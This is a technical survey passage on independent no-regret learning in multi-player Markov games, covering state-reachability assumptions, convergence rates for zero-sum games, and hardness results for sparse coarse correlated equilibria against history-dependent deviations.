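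### What β measures

An episode visits exactly one state at each step, so the probabilities of visiting the states at a given step add up to 1. If the step with the most states has n of them, β is at most 1/n. In the power-grid game, which has 39 states per period, β cannot exceed 0.026.

Someone who knew the game could compute β by backward planning, treating all the players as one agent that minimizes the chance of visiting a state s, and repeating this for every s. The chance of visiting s is linear in the action probabilities that a player uses in any one state, so a deterministic joint policy attains the minimum. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so β is positive unless some joint policy avoids a state with certainty.

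In a game with deterministic transitions, each deterministic joint policy follows a single path and misses every state off that path. So β = 0 whenever some step has more than one possible state, and minimum reachability therefore fails in any board game without dice.

Random disturbances make β positive. Suppose each move slips with probability p, and a slip leads to one of the n states at the next step, chosen uniformly at random. Each of those states then has probability at least p/n, whatever happened before, so β is at least p/n. This bound does not shrink as the horizon grows, because a single slip on the preceding move can lead to any of them. The two-step example is such a game, with p = 0.2, n = 2 and β = 0.1.

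A large β means that the players have little influence over which state they reach. Every joint policy puts probability at least β on each of the n states, so a total of nβ is fixed and switching policies can shift at most 1 − nβ, which is 0.8 in the example. If β equals 1/n, nothing the players do affects which state occurs at that step.

### Action coverage and state coverage

The guaranteed number of trials of each action in a block is proportional to both γ and β. The player enforces the minimum action probability γ, but the proof has to assume β because it depends on the transitions and the other players, so the player cannot enforce it.

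The proof needs less than the assumption provides, however. It uses only the policies that the algorithm plays, and these give every action at least probability γ. Suppose all players have A actions and uniformly random play reaches s with probability ρ. On the way to s, m players make at most H − 1 choices each, and each choice is at least γA times as likely as under random play. The algorithm's policies therefore reach s with probability at least

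ρ · (γA)^(m(H−1)).

In the version of the two-step game where both players must go left to have any chance of reaching x, β = 0 but ρ = 0.225. With γ = 0.05, the players still reach x at least once every 444 episodes or so on average. Randomizing over actions gives some state coverage by itself, but the exponent makes that coverage useless in long games.

### A chain that random play almost never completes

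Consider a game with two players, two actions each and a horizon of ten steps. Each step has one state on a chain and one state off it. In a state on the chain, one of the four joint actions is correct and leads to the next state on the chain. The other three lead off the chain for the rest of the episode. The only loss comes at the end, when each player loses 1 unless all ten joint actions were correct.

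Random play reaches the last state on the chain with probability 4⁻⁹, or once in 262,144 episodes, and completes the chain once in about a million. In general, it reaches the last state with probability A^(−m(H−1)). With ten players instead of two, that probability is about 8·10⁻²⁸. Until the group completes the chain, each player's loss is 1 in every episode, so learners that only average their losses have no basis for preferring any action.

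Now suppose each move slips with probability 0.2 to one of the two next states, chosen at random. The players then reach the last state on the chain in at least 10% of episodes, even if they always choose wrongly. They can learn the right action there, then the right action one step earlier, and so on. The assumption thus replaces one search for ten right choices in a row with ten short searches. Optimism bonuses and policy covers achieve something similar without slips by directing the players back to the edge of what they have explored.

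Players can have low regret without finding the end of the chain. If both choose wrongly in the first step, neither can get onto the chain by changing only its own action, so neither has any regret. But if player 2 always chooses correctly, player 1 has a regret of 1 for each episode in which it fails. Random play needs 1,024 episodes on average to succeed, or about a billion with 30 steps.

A player's regret therefore depends on the states it could reach on its own, given the other players' policies. β-reachability requires much more, since play must reach every state under all policies.

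### Zero-sum games with bounded travel times

For two-player zero-sum games, researchers have improved the rates under this kind of assumption and tried to weaken the assumption. Most of their work concerns continuing games, which never reset to s₁ and discount later losses by a constant factor. The usual counterpart of β-reachability in these games is that, under every pair of stationary policies, the expected time to get from any state to any other is at most W. If an episodic game with constant β restarts forever, W is at most H·(1 + 1/β), which is 22 steps in the two-step example.

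The duality gap measures success. It is the sum of what each of the two players could gain by deviating, from the worst starting state. The strongest results concern last-iterate convergence, where the gap shrinks for the current policies themselves, so the players do not need to mix past policies.

*Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2021) combines optimistic updates with blocks of steps in which policies stay fixed. To estimate values within ε_Q, a player needs about 1/ε_Q² trials of each action. The rarest actions have probability of order ε_Q, so a block takes about 1/ε_Q³ steps. After K blocks, the average gap is of order 1/√K + √ε_Q. Reducing it to ε takes K = ε⁻² blocks with ε_Q = ε², or ε⁻⁸ steps in total. The gap for the final policies also shrinks as t^(−1/8), with a constant that depends on the game.

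Their players must update at the same time and know a bound on W. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023) removes both requirements. Its players update after every step, and a penalty on concentrated policies stops them from cycling. After t steps, the gap of the current policies is of order t^(−1/(9+ν)) for any ν > 0, but the constant contains W^(2+1/ν). With ν = 1, reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of W³⁰/ε¹⁰ steps.

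*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, October 2026) improved the rate to t^(−1/4) under the same assumption. Reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of A⁴·H⁹·W/ε⁴ steps, where H = 1/(1 − discount factor) is the effective horizon. The gaps over T steps add up to order T^(3/4), compared with the T^(7/8) regret that Erez and colleagues derived from the 2021 result. Zhang also cites a lower bound of order t^(−1/4), in mean square, for single-state games, so faster travel between states cannot improve the exponent much further.

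Zhang's algorithm depends directly on the travel-time bound. It divides play into periods, each of which ends only when it has at least one observation from every state, and it updates its value estimates only between periods. Under the assumption, a period lasts about W steps, up to logarithmic factors. In a continuing version of the chain, a single period could take exponentially long.

### Weaker assumptions and weaker guarantees

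Cai and colleagues also analysed games with no condition on the transitions, adding optimism bonuses to their algorithm. They proved path convergence at a rate of t^(−1/10). Path convergence measures, at each state the players visit, how much they could gain in the current step if both played an equilibrium from the next step on. The number of steps with a gain above u is of order 1/u⁹, ignoring its dependence on other quantities. The gain therefore exceeds t^(−1/10) in a fraction of order t^(−1/10) of the first t steps.

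Path convergence keeps the average losses close to the value of the game, but it can miss serious weaknesses. If player 2 could steer play into a state where player 1's policy is still poor, that move is valued under path convergence as if player 1 would play well there. The move therefore looks unprofitable, and the weakness isn't counted. The duality gap would include it in full.

Another approach keeps the stronger measure and assumes less about the transitions. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) has players move gradually towards a softened best response, which gives every action some probability. The method needs about 1/ε² samples, but this only brings the error within ε of a fixed bias that the softening causes.

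Less softening reduces the bias but makes some actions exponentially rare. *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2024), by the same group, avoids this problem by adding a minimum exploration probability. It assumes that every pair of deterministic policies leads from each state to every other without a fixed cycle. As with β, the condition covers only deterministic policies, and the paper proves that the randomized policies the algorithm plays also reach every state.

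Ouhamma and Kamgarpour sought an unbiased result under a weaker condition in *Learning Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023). The conference version, *Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2026), requires only that some joint policy visits every state and approaches its long-run visiting frequencies in finite time. The players do not need to know this policy, but their step sizes depend on how often it visits the state it visits least.

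The example has three states, 0, 1 and 2. From state 0, action a leads to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and action b leads to 0 or 1. The other two states lead to 0 or 1. If player 1 chooses a with probability ξ, the long-run share of time in state 2 is ξ/(4 + 2ξ). This is 1/6 when ξ = 1 and 0 when ξ = 0, so no travel-time bound holds for all policies. If a second player has an action that blocks the way to state 2, that player can keep the game out of it whatever player 1 does. The weaker assumption still holds, because some joint policy uses action a without blocking.

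The algorithm replaces the exponential softening with one based on Tsallis entropy, which gives poor actions a much higher probability. With two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, and softening parameters of 0.1 for the exponential rule and 10 for the Tsallis rule, the guaranteed minimum probability rises from about 10⁻⁸⁷ to about 4·10⁻⁴.

Ouhamma and Kamgarpour state that the number of samples is polynomial, but it cannot be polynomial in the number of states. At best, it is polynomial in 1/ε for a fixed game. A counterexample is a continuing chain of n states in which only player 1's actions matter. A wrong action returns play to the start, and player 2 pays player 1 one unit for a right action in the last state. A policy that errs with probability 1/n visits every state at least 1/(2n) of the time, so the minimum reachability assumption holds. However, the algorithm starts with random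 play and value estimates of zero, and neither changes until the first payment. With two actions, that takes about 2^(n+1) steps on average, or about two billion for n = 30.

| | Assumption about reaching states | What converges | Rate after t steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wei and colleagues** | Bounded travel time under all policies, with a known bound | Final policies | t^(−1/8) |
| ***Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning*** | All deterministic policies connect all states, without fixed cycles | Final policies, in expectation | t^(−1/8) |
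| **Cai and colleagues** | Bounded travel time under all policies | Current policies at every step | t^(−1/(9+ν)) |
| **Zhang** | Bounded travel time under all policies | Current policies at every step | t^(−1/4) |
| **Cai and colleagues** | None | Play along the path, given equilibrium play afterwards | t^(−1/10) |
| **Ouhamma and Kamgarpour** | One joint policy covers all states | Final policies, in expectation | Polynomial in t for a fixed game, at best |

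None of these rates carries over to general-sum games, because the proofs rely on one player's gain being the other's loss.

### Using a simulator

A simulator, or generative model, removes the exploration problem in a different way. The learner picks any state and joint action, and the simulator draws the losses and next state. Chen, Chi and colleagues explain that this separates the statistical difficulty of estimating values from the difficulty of reaching states.

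The players can then learn a Markov CCE by working backwards from the last step, without having to reach the late states through play. In each state they run their bandit learners for K simulated rounds, with the value estimates for the next step held fixed. The average regret in a state is of order H·√(A/K), and the errors add up over H steps, so K must be of order H⁴A/ε². With S states per step, this comes to H⁵·S·A/ε² simulated transitions, ignoring logarithms. In 2022, Gen Li, Yuejie Chi and others improved the dependence on the horizon with a bound of H⁴·S·ΣAᵢ/ε². Their bound is smaller when there are fewer players than steps.

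V-learning needs H⁵·S·A/ε² episodes of H transitions each, so even the simpler simulator method saves a factor of H. The saving is modest because V-learning already explores efficiently. A simulator saves much more compared with random play, which needs a million episodes in the ten-step chain. Even a simulator that can only return to states already seen lets the players find each right joint action there in about four tries, or about 40 in total.

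Mistakes in a simulator have no real consequences, so regret during learning is no longer a concern. But a simulator doesn't help players who must learn in the real environment, such as drivers who cannot restart their journey from an arbitrary junction.

### Does low regret require the assumption?

V-learning and the policy-cover methods learn equilibria without β, but it's unclear whether players learning independently can also keep their regret low without it. Erez and colleagues point out that V-learning has no known guarantee of this kind. Their bandit algorithm needs β, and the 2026 algorithm of Yorulmaz and colleagues also has a reachability condition. The exponential lower bound for arbitrary opponents doesn't settle the question because it doesn't cover self-play.

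Erez and colleagues derive their T^(8/9) bound from β-reachability and their T^(3/4) bound for full feedback. If the full-feedback bound holds, a similar derivation gives regret that grows more slowly than T even without the reachability assumption. The minimum action probability already guarantees some coverage of every state that random play can reach. Replacing β in the earlier calculation with that guarantee, which is proportional to γ^(m(H−1)), changes the best γ and gives regret of order

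T^(1 − 1/(9 + m(H−1))).

For two players and two steps, this is T^(10/11). For the power grid's ten households and five periods, it is T^(48/49), and halving the average regret would take about 6·10¹⁴ times as many episodes. The open question is therefore whether independent learners can achieve low regret in a number of episodes polynomial in the horizon and the number of players.

The block method averages only losses that the player incurred, so an unvisited state has no effect on the average. Adding V-learning's optimism bonuses could give the player an incentive to visit such states, but the bonuses would also change the losses that the learners respond to, and the regret proof works only if the policies change slowly.

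The corresponding question is open even for zero-sum games. Cai and colleagues describe it as a major open problem to find a natural algorithm that explores by itself, lets the players learn independently and makes their policies converge to equilibrium. Zhang's 2026 result improves the rate but keeps the travel-time assumption.

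## Why no-regret play is intractable against history-dependent deviations

The algorithms in the previous sections have low regret against each player's best Markov policy. A player can sometimes do better by choosing actions based on the history of the episode. In March 2023, Foster and colleagues proved that learners cannot efficiently keep regret low against these history-dependent deviations. Their theorems apply even in self-play or when a central planner chooses everyone's policies.

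The planner has to find T product policies, one per episode, such that each player's regret against history-dependent policies is at most εT. Independent learners always produce product policies, because each learner draws its own random bits. If the regret meets this bound, the uniform mixture π̄ of the T policies is an ε-CCE, by the argument in the first section. Foster and colleagues call this equilibrium sparse, because it mixes only T product policies, and they prove that sparse CCE are hard to find by any method. They divide all losses by H, so their ε is a gain per step.

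### The three theorems

Let n be the size of the game, meaning the largest of S, A, H and the number of bits in any single loss or transition probability.

| | Two players | Three players | m + 1 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policies in the sequence** | Markov | History-dependent, with polynomial-size descriptions | Any |
| **Knowledge of the game** | Complete | Complete | Only through queries |
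| **Episodes covered** | T < exp(ε²·√n/32) | T < exp(ε²·n/16) | T < exp(c·m) for a constant c |
| **Assumption** | PPAD ≠ P | PPAD is not contained in RP | None |
| **Conclusion** | No polynomial-time algorithm | No polynomial-time algorithm | At least 2^Ω(m) queries for ε of order 1/m |

PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to finding a second dead end in an exponentially large network of paths, given one dead end. A second one always exists, but the path to it may be exponentially long. The Nash equilibrium problem from the first section is among the hardest in this class. Here, RP is the class of search problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time with probability at least 2/3, reporting failure otherwise.

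The two-player theorem rules out any efficient algorithm with a regret bound of the form T^(1−c) times a polynomial in n, for any constant c > 0. With such a bound, the average regret after polynomially many episodes would be small enough to yield a Nash equilibrium. Under the stronger assumption that PPAD problems take nearly exponential time, Foster and colleagues also rule out reaching a fixed constant accuracy, even with somewhat more than polynomially many episodes.

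### What a player learns from the first step

In the two-step example from the section on Markov equilibria, player 2 picks one of two actions at random and repeats it in the second step, where player 1 does best to match it. Player 2's behaviour is equivalent to an even mixture of two Markov policies, "always the first action" and "always the second". Player 1 can tell from its first loss which policy player 2 is using, so its best reply in the second step depends on the history, even though each policy in the mixture is Markov.

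Suppose player 2 uses one policy in odd episodes and the other in even ones. Player 1's average loss is then 1/2 per episode under every Markov policy, so it has no regret against Markov deviations whichever one it plays. But a policy that remembers the first loss has an average loss of only 1/4, so player 1's regret against history-dependent deviations is T/4 if it plays a Markov policy.

### Why a small mixture must contain a Nash equilibrium

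The proof extends this idea to long episodes. Consider Chicken from the first section, repeated for H steps, with both players seeing all past actions. There are three natural ways to mix policies:

- The mediator draws (Dare, Yield), (Yield, Dare) or (Yield, Yield) with equal probability and the players repeat that profile throughout the episode. Each loses 2/7 per step on average. But after one step, player 1 knows what player 2 will keep doing, and the best reply lowers its expected loss to 5/21. Taking into account the slightly higher loss in the first step, it gains (H − 2)/21 over the episode.
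- The mediator draws only between (Dare, Yield) and (Yield, Dare), again for the whole episode. Player 1 can still work out which profile it is in, but both profiles are Nash equilibria, so it has nothing to gain.
- The mediator draws afresh from the three profiles in every step. Past actions then reveal nothing about the next draw, and following the recommendations is an equilibrium with a loss of 2/7 per step. Written as a mixture of policies for whole episodes, however, this has 3^H components.

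A player who remembers the history of play can thus gain by deviating from a small mixture unless some of its components are close to Nash equilibria. Finding a small mixture that rules out such gains would therefore also yield an approximate Nash equilibrium, which is computationally hard to find.

#### The game in the proof

Foster and colleagues start from an arbitrary two-player normal-form game with k actions per player and build a Markov game with about k steps. In odd steps, the players play the normal-form game, and the next state records both actions. In even steps, their actions have no effect, and play returns to the original state. The Markov game has k² + 1 states, which is why √n appears in the two-player theorem.

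Suppose an algorithm has produced T product Markov policies for this game. Player 1 considers a deviation against their mixture, without knowing which policy t the draw has selected. It proceeds as follows:

1. It gives each of the T policies a weight of 1/T.
2. In each odd step, it predicts player 2's action by the weighted average q of what the T policies prescribe for player 2, and plays a best response to q.
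3. It multiplies each policy's weight by the probability which that policy gave to player 2's actual action, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

This is Vovk's aggregating algorithm, a method from online learning. In this setting it is the same as updating beliefs by Bayes' rule.

#### How quickly the deviator learns

The predictions assign player 2's whole action sequence the average of its probabilities under the T policies, which is at least 1/T times its probability under the true policy. The deviator's total log loss over the episode therefore exceeds that of the true policy by at most log T.

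Let d_h be the total variation distance between the prediction and player 2's true distribution in step h, that is, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. The expected shortfall in score in one step is at least d_h², by Pinsker's inequality. There are H/2 odd steps, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σ_h E[d_h] ≤ √((H/2) · log T).

The average error per odd step is at most √(2·log T/H), which is small if H is much larger than log T. Even a mixture of very many policies becomes easy to predict in a long episode, because the number of steps needed grows only logarithmically with the number of policies.

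Playing a best response to the prediction costs at most 2·d_h more than a best response to the truth. Now suppose that none of the T policies prescribes an ε₀-Nash equilibrium of the normal-form game in any odd step. For every policy and every odd step, one of the two players could then save more than ε₀ by switching actions. If both players consider the same kind of deviation, their separate gains add up to at least

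ε₀/2 − 4·√(log T/H).

For T < exp(H·ε₀²/256), the players' combined gain is more than ε₀/4, so one of them gains more than ε₀/8. So if the mixture is an ε₀/8-CCE, some policy must prescribe an ε₀-Nash equilibrium at some step. There are only HT/2 candidates, and each is easy to check.

Foster and colleagues treat the combined gain of ε₀/4 as if a single player made it. Correcting this doubles the error of the resulting Nash equilibrium from 4ε to 8ε, which does not affect the hardness result.

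The constants in the argument are large. With T = 1,000,000 episodes and ε₀ = 0.1, each episode must have about 354,000 steps. The episode length H must also grow with log T, so the argument doesn't rule out efficient learning in games with only a few steps.

#### Why this does not contradict the bounds for Markov deviations

In the repeated game, every odd step takes place in the same state, so a Markov deviator cannot use what it has seen and can respond only to the mixture's average behaviour. In Chicken, if the mixture draws one of the three profiles for the whole episode, player 2 Dares with probability 1/3 in each step. Player 1's loss per step is then at least 1/3 under any Markov deviation and 2/7 under the recommendations, so the mixture is an equilibrium against Markov deviations.

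The T^(3/4) bound for Markov deviations could therefore be true even though no efficient algorithm has a similar bound for history-dependent deviations. The error in its proof is a separate problem.

#### Sparse equilibria in normal-form games

The argument depends on repetition. In a normal-form game, standard low-regret algorithms efficiently find an ε-CCE that mixes about log A/ε² product distributions. Much smaller mixtures may still be hard to find. A CCE with one component is a Nash equilibrium, and *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria* (2023) describes the complexity of finding a CCE with two components as open. *Computational Lower Bounds for Regret Minimization in Normal-Form Games* (2024) provides evidence that sparse equilibria are intractable for the stricter CE, by extending lower bounds for sum-of-squares methods, a powerful family of optimization algorithms.

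### Players who can punish a deviation

The two-player proof fails if the policies in the sequence may depend on history. In repeated Chicken, suppose both players Yield but threaten to Dare for the rest of the episode if the other ever Dares. A player who Dares reduces their loss by 1/7 once, then incurs a loss of at least 5/7 in every remaining step. Except near the end of the episode, neither player gains by deviating, although (Yield, Yield) is not a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. By the folk theorem, repeated games have many more Nash equilibria than one-shot games. Some of these equilibria may be easier to find.

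To close this loophole, Foster and colleagues add a third player, the kibitzer, following a construction that Christian Borgs and others published in 2008. In every step, the kibitzer names one of the other players and an action for it. The named player pays the kibitzer whatever it would have saved by taking that action, or receives money if the action would have increased its loss. The original losses are used only to calculate these payments.

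In Chicken, if both players Yield, the kibitzer can collect 1/7 by telling player 1 to Dare. If player 1 Dares and player 2 Yields, neither could have done better, so the kibitzer can collect at most 0.

The argument then goes as follows:

1. Each ordinary player can predict the others' actions and play a best response. The kibitzer cannot then suggest much of an improvement, so in a sparse CCE no ordinary player pays much on average.
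2. The payments add up to zero, so the kibitzer doesn't receive much either.
3. The kibitzer could deviate by predicting the others' actions and always naming the most profitable improvement. Since the mixture is a CCE, this cannot earn it much more than it already gets.
4. With this deviation, the kibitzer earns the largest improvement available in each step, up to the error in its predictions. In some step this improvement must be small, which means that the predicted play is close to a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

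The other players cannot punish the kibitzer, because whatever they do, it can find advice that incurs no loss. To make the predictions, all players need to see one another's actions, so the construction encodes the joint action in the last digits of each player's loss.

The near-equilibrium now appears in the kibitzer's predictions rather than in the list of policies, so finding it requires simulating an episode. One simulation finds it with probability at least 1/3. Because this procedure is randomized, the three-player theorem needs an assumption about randomized algorithms.

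It is an open question whether sparse CCE with history-dependent policies are also hard to find in two-player games. Michael Littman and Peter Stone showed in 2005 that one can find a Nash equilibrium of an infinitely repeated two-player game in polynomial time. Foster and colleagues note that this result extends to finite horizons, so repeating a two-player game cannot give the hardness result.

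### Unknown games with many players

The third theorem allows the learner unlimited computing time. It assumes that the learner does not know the game but can query any state and joint action to get the exact losses and transition probabilities. These queries give more information than players get from an episode.

Aviad Rubinstein showed in 2016 that finding a Nash equilibrium of an m-player game to within a constant error can take 2^Ω(m) such queries, even with two actions per player. The kibitzer construction extends this lower bound to sparse CCE. In the theorem's Markov games, the numbers of states, actions and steps are polynomial in m. If players make polynomially many queries per episode, they need exponentially many episodes to bring their average regret below order 1/m.

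In normal-form games, by contrast, a player's regret under bandit feedback is of order √(A·T), regardless of the number of other players. In Markov games with a fixed number of players, the query bound is not an obstacle either, because a learner can estimate the whole game and then search for an equilibrium, so the remaining difficulty is computational.

### Why V-learning can still find an equilibrium

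V-learning runs in polynomial time and plays product Markov policies while it learns. By the two-player theorem, these policies cannot have low regret in every game unless PPAD = P. This settles a question that had been open since 2021.

V-learning's output can still be a CCE because it is far from sparse. In the replay procedure, the players make a new random draw in each state they reach. Writing the output as a mixture of product policies requires fixing the result of every possible draw in advance. Foster and colleagues show that the mixture needs at most T^(THS+1) components, where T is the number of training episodes and S the number of states per step. After 1,000 episodes of the two-step example in the first section, the bound is 10^9003.

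This number is an upper bound, but the hardness theorems imply that no efficient algorithm can avoid some exponential growth. For accuracies that shrink polynomially with the size of the game, the number of components in V-learning's output matches the lower bound up to a polynomial in the exponent.

#### Shared randomness during play

The theorems also assume that players use product policies in every episode. If they may share random bits, they can run V-learning for N episodes and then play its output for the remaining T − N. Each player's regret is at most H per episode during learning and of order √(H⁵·S·A/N) per episode afterwards. Setting N to about H·(SA)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) gives a total regret of order

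H² · (SA)^(1/3) · T^(2/3),

ignoring logarithmic factors, and this holds against history-dependent deviations. Foster and colleagues derive the same T^(2/3) rate for V-learning and T^(3/4) for SPoCMAR.

Players with shared randomness can turn any efficient method for learning an equilibrium into an efficient method for keeping regret low. However, some players, such as drivers or competing firms, may have no common source of random bits. They could then learn an equilibrium but not play it, and to keep regret low they would have to approximate it with a small number of product policies.

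### Opponents who do not run the same algorithm

Regret is even harder to control outside self-play. For players who face arbitrary Markov policies, it has a lower bound of order min{√(2^H·T), T}, quoted in the first section. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves this bound with a game that works like a combination lock. The player chooses one of two actions at each step and avoids a high loss at the end only if all H choices match a secret combination of H bits.

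Each step has two states, one on the right path and one off it. The opponent randomly assigns their labels in every episode, so the player cannot tell from the states whether it has already left the right path. Its only useful feedback is the final loss, so it faces a bandit problem with 2^H possible action sequences, where H is the number of steps. With 20 steps, its regret can grow linearly with the number of episodes T for about a million episodes.

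The problem remains even when the player sees the opponent's actions. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) shows that if the opponent picks one of H unknown Markov policies at random in each episode, the player's regret against the best Markov policy is still at least of order min{T, 2^H}/H. If the opponent reveals its full policy after every episode, the player can reduce that regret to order H²·S·A·√T. But regret against history-dependent policies can remain of order min{T, 2^H}, even if the opponent plays only deterministic Markov policies.

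None of these lower bounds covers self-play, so Foster and colleagues needed a different proof.

#### A weaker benchmark

Players can do better if they compare themselves only with the value of the game, as in the T^(2/3) bound of Tian and colleagues from the section on blocks. Researchers call this standard Nash-value regret. In November 2026, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, improved the bound to

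H^(3/2) · S · √(A·T),

up to logarithms, where S is the total number of states. The dependence on T and A is optimal. Their bound also holds for a stricter benchmark, the value of a game in which the opponent may use in each state only the action distributions it actually used there. If the opponent never changes its policy, this is the same as external regret.

Earlier algorithms, which were versions of V-learning, could not easily achieve regret below T^(2/3) because their value estimates lag behind changes in the opponent's play. Suppose a second-step state has loss 0 for the first T − T^(2/3) episodes and loss 1 for the last T^(2/3). A running average barely moves in the last phase, so it passes a total loss of at most T^(1/3) back to the first step, although the player actually loses T^(2/3). Forgetting old data faster reduces the lag but makes the estimates noisier.

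The new algorithm avoids this by keeping candidate tables of state values, each with its own policy, and adjusting their weights. There can be up to (HT + 1)^S tables. For the two-step example, with three non-terminal states and 1,000 episodes, this is about 8 billion, so the method isn't computationally efficient.

In general-sum games, low Nash-value regret is also weak evidence that play is near equilibrium. In one-shot Chicken, a player can guarantee a loss of at most 5/7 by Yielding. Suppose the players both Dare half the time and both Yield the rest of the time. Each loses 4/7 on average, which is less than 5/7, but either player could reduce its loss to 3/7 by always Yielding.

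### When the policy must be the same at every step

As noted in the section on Markov equilibria, CCE are also hard to compute in discounted games if the policy must be stationary, meaning that it uses the same joint distribution whenever play reaches a given state. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* proves this even for two players who take turns, with a constant discount factor and constant accuracy. The hardness result is unconditional if the policy must be an equilibrium from every starting state. If it only has to be an equilibrium from the given starting distribution, hardness at constant accuracy depends on an additional conjecture.

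In a turn-based game, only one player's action matters in each state, so there is nothing to correlate. Any stationary CCE therefore gives a Nash equilibrium, and the known hardness of finding Nash equilibria applies to stationary CCE too. This argument left open whether stationary CCE are still hard to find in games where correlation matters.

In *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (July 2026), Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues showed that computing a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is PPAD-complete even with two players and two actions each. In the games they study, both players affect the losses, but only one, the controller, affects the transitions. The problem is hard even though a CCE in these games need not correspond to a Nash equilibrium.

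The proof encodes a logical circuit in the game. Each state represents one value in the circuit, and the other player does best by matching the controller's action there. The controller's incentives come from the states its actions lead to, and these transitions are chosen so that any stationary CCE satisfies the rules of every gate.

In these single-controller games, only the controller's policy affects how often play visits each state, so low-regret learning is efficient, at least against stationary Markov deviations. The players can then use a common seed to draw one of their past joint policies and follow it throughout. The difficulty arises only if they must make a new draw in each state from one fixed joint distribution.

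In finite-horizon games, backward induction efficiently computes a Markov CCE that draws a new joint action in each state. But it is hard to find a small mixture of product policies that withstands history-dependent deviations. Yorulmaz and colleagues have since proved a computational lower bound for independent learning in discounted games as well.

### When players see all their recommendations in advance

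In a normal-form correlated equilibrium, each player sees its complete recommended policy before the first step, and no player can gain by deviating, even if the deviation depends on both the history and the full recommendation. Anagnostides and colleagues showed in October 2026 how to compute such an equilibrium efficiently when the number of players is fixed.

Ordinary backward planning does not achieve this. Their example uses the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. Both players lose 1 if they go to different concerts. If both choose Bach, player 1 loses 0 and player 2 loses 1/2. If both choose Stravinsky, these losses are swapped. Before this game begins, player 1 may opt out and lose 3/8.

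Suppose the mediator recommends Bach to both players or Stravinsky to both, with equal probability. Player 1's expected loss from entering is 1/4, so it enters under backward planning. But if player 1 knows beforehand that the recommendation will be Stravinsky, its expected loss from entering is 1/2, and it does better by opting out. This reduces its loss by 1/8 half the time, or by 1/16 on average.

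#### Recommendations that do not reveal a player's prospects

The solution is to use only what Anagnostides and colleagues call constant-expectation correlated equilibria, in which a player who obeys expects the same loss whatever the recommendation. Always recommending Bach qualifies, and player 1 would then enter. The three-way draw in Chicken doesn't qualify, because a player expects to lose nothing when told to Dare and 3/7 when told to Yield.

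Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. In each state, it goes through a grid of possible expected losses for each player and uses linear programming to look for a correlated equilibrium with losses close to those values. It draws the recommendations independently in different states. A player who has seen its own policy therefore faces a Markov decision process, so remembering the past doesn't help.

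For m players, the running time is

S · (AH/ε)^O(m),

times a polynomial in the number of bits needed to describe the game. With H = 5 and ε = 0.1, on a scale where total losses lie between 0 and 1, the grid has 51 values per player. The algorithm may have to try 2,601 combinations per state for two players, but about 10¹⁷ for ten.

This is compatible with the hardness of sparse CCE, because drawing independently in each state can produce exponentially many joint policies. A planner can efficiently compute an equilibrium that satisfies much stronger conditions than a CCE, as long as the equilibrium doesn't have to consist of a few product policies.

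The exponential dependence on the number of players may be unavoidable for this approach. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the problem is PPAD-hard, even with two steps, if recommendations in different states are independent. The hardness result holds for many players with two actions each and ε of order 1/m, and for three players if ε is exponentially small. Correlating the recommendations across states might avoid the difficulty, but nobody has shown how. The algorithm also needs a central planner who knows the game, and finding a version that players could learn from experience is an open problem.

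## A 2026 algorithm that withstands history-dependent deviations

The hardness theorems of Foster and colleagues rule out efficient low-regret learning in long games but have little bearing on short ones. In September 2026, Yorulmaz and colleagues gave an algorithm that keeps every player's regret low against history-dependent deviations in any general-sum Markov game with full feedback. Players play product Markov policies and share no policies, losses or random bits, but they must run the same algorithm with the same settings, which depend on H and T. The algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H.

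### Slow learners early, fast learners late

Each player again runs an optimistic mirror descent learner in every state, with the two updates described in the section on full feedback. The penalty and step sizes differ from those in the algorithm of Erez and colleagues. Each player needs only one learner per state because the algorithm is designed for low external regret.

The penalty comes from a smoothed entropy:

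D(x, y) = Σₐ (x(a) + 1/A) · log[ (x(a) + 1/A)/(y(a) + 1/A) ].

Adding 1/A to every probability keeps D below 2·log(A + 1), however small y(a) becomes. Suppose a player with two actions plays one of them with probability one in a million. The distance from this strategy to one that plays the same action 99% of the time is about 1.1 under the smoothed entropy and about a million under the log-barrier. This algorithm therefore doesn't need the minimum probability γ that Erez and colleagues needed even with full feedback.

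The probability of a neglected action also recovers faster. In the earlier example where player 2 suddenly starts to Dare, the log-barrier learner took about 3,500 episodes to play Yield half the time. With the same step size of 0.1, a learner using the smoothed entropy takes about 40 episodes, even if its probability of playing Yield had fallen to 0.

The step size depends on the step h of the episode at which a state occurs:

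η_h = η₀ · T^(−α_h), with α_h = (3(H − h) + 1)/(3H + 1).

The learning rate is smallest at the start of the episode and largest at the end. With H = 2, η₀ = 1 and ten million episodes, it is 0.0001 in s₁ and 0.1 in x, so a shift that takes 40 episodes in x takes about 40,000 in s₁.

The reason is the problem of unknown weights. The weight on a learner's mistakes in x depends on how often a deviating player would reach x, and this changes whenever play in s₁ changes. If play in s₁ changes a thousand times more slowly than play in x, the learner in x faces nearly constant weights and has time to adapt.

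### Why remembering the episode gains little

The proof splits the regret by history instead of by state. For any history-dependent policy μ of player i,

Σₜ [ Vᵢ(s₁; πₜ) − Vᵢ(s₁; μ, πₜ,₋ᵢ) ] = Σ_τ Σₜ dₜ(τ) · Σₐ [ πᵢᵗ(a | s) − μ(a | τ) ] · Qᵢ(s, a; πₜ).

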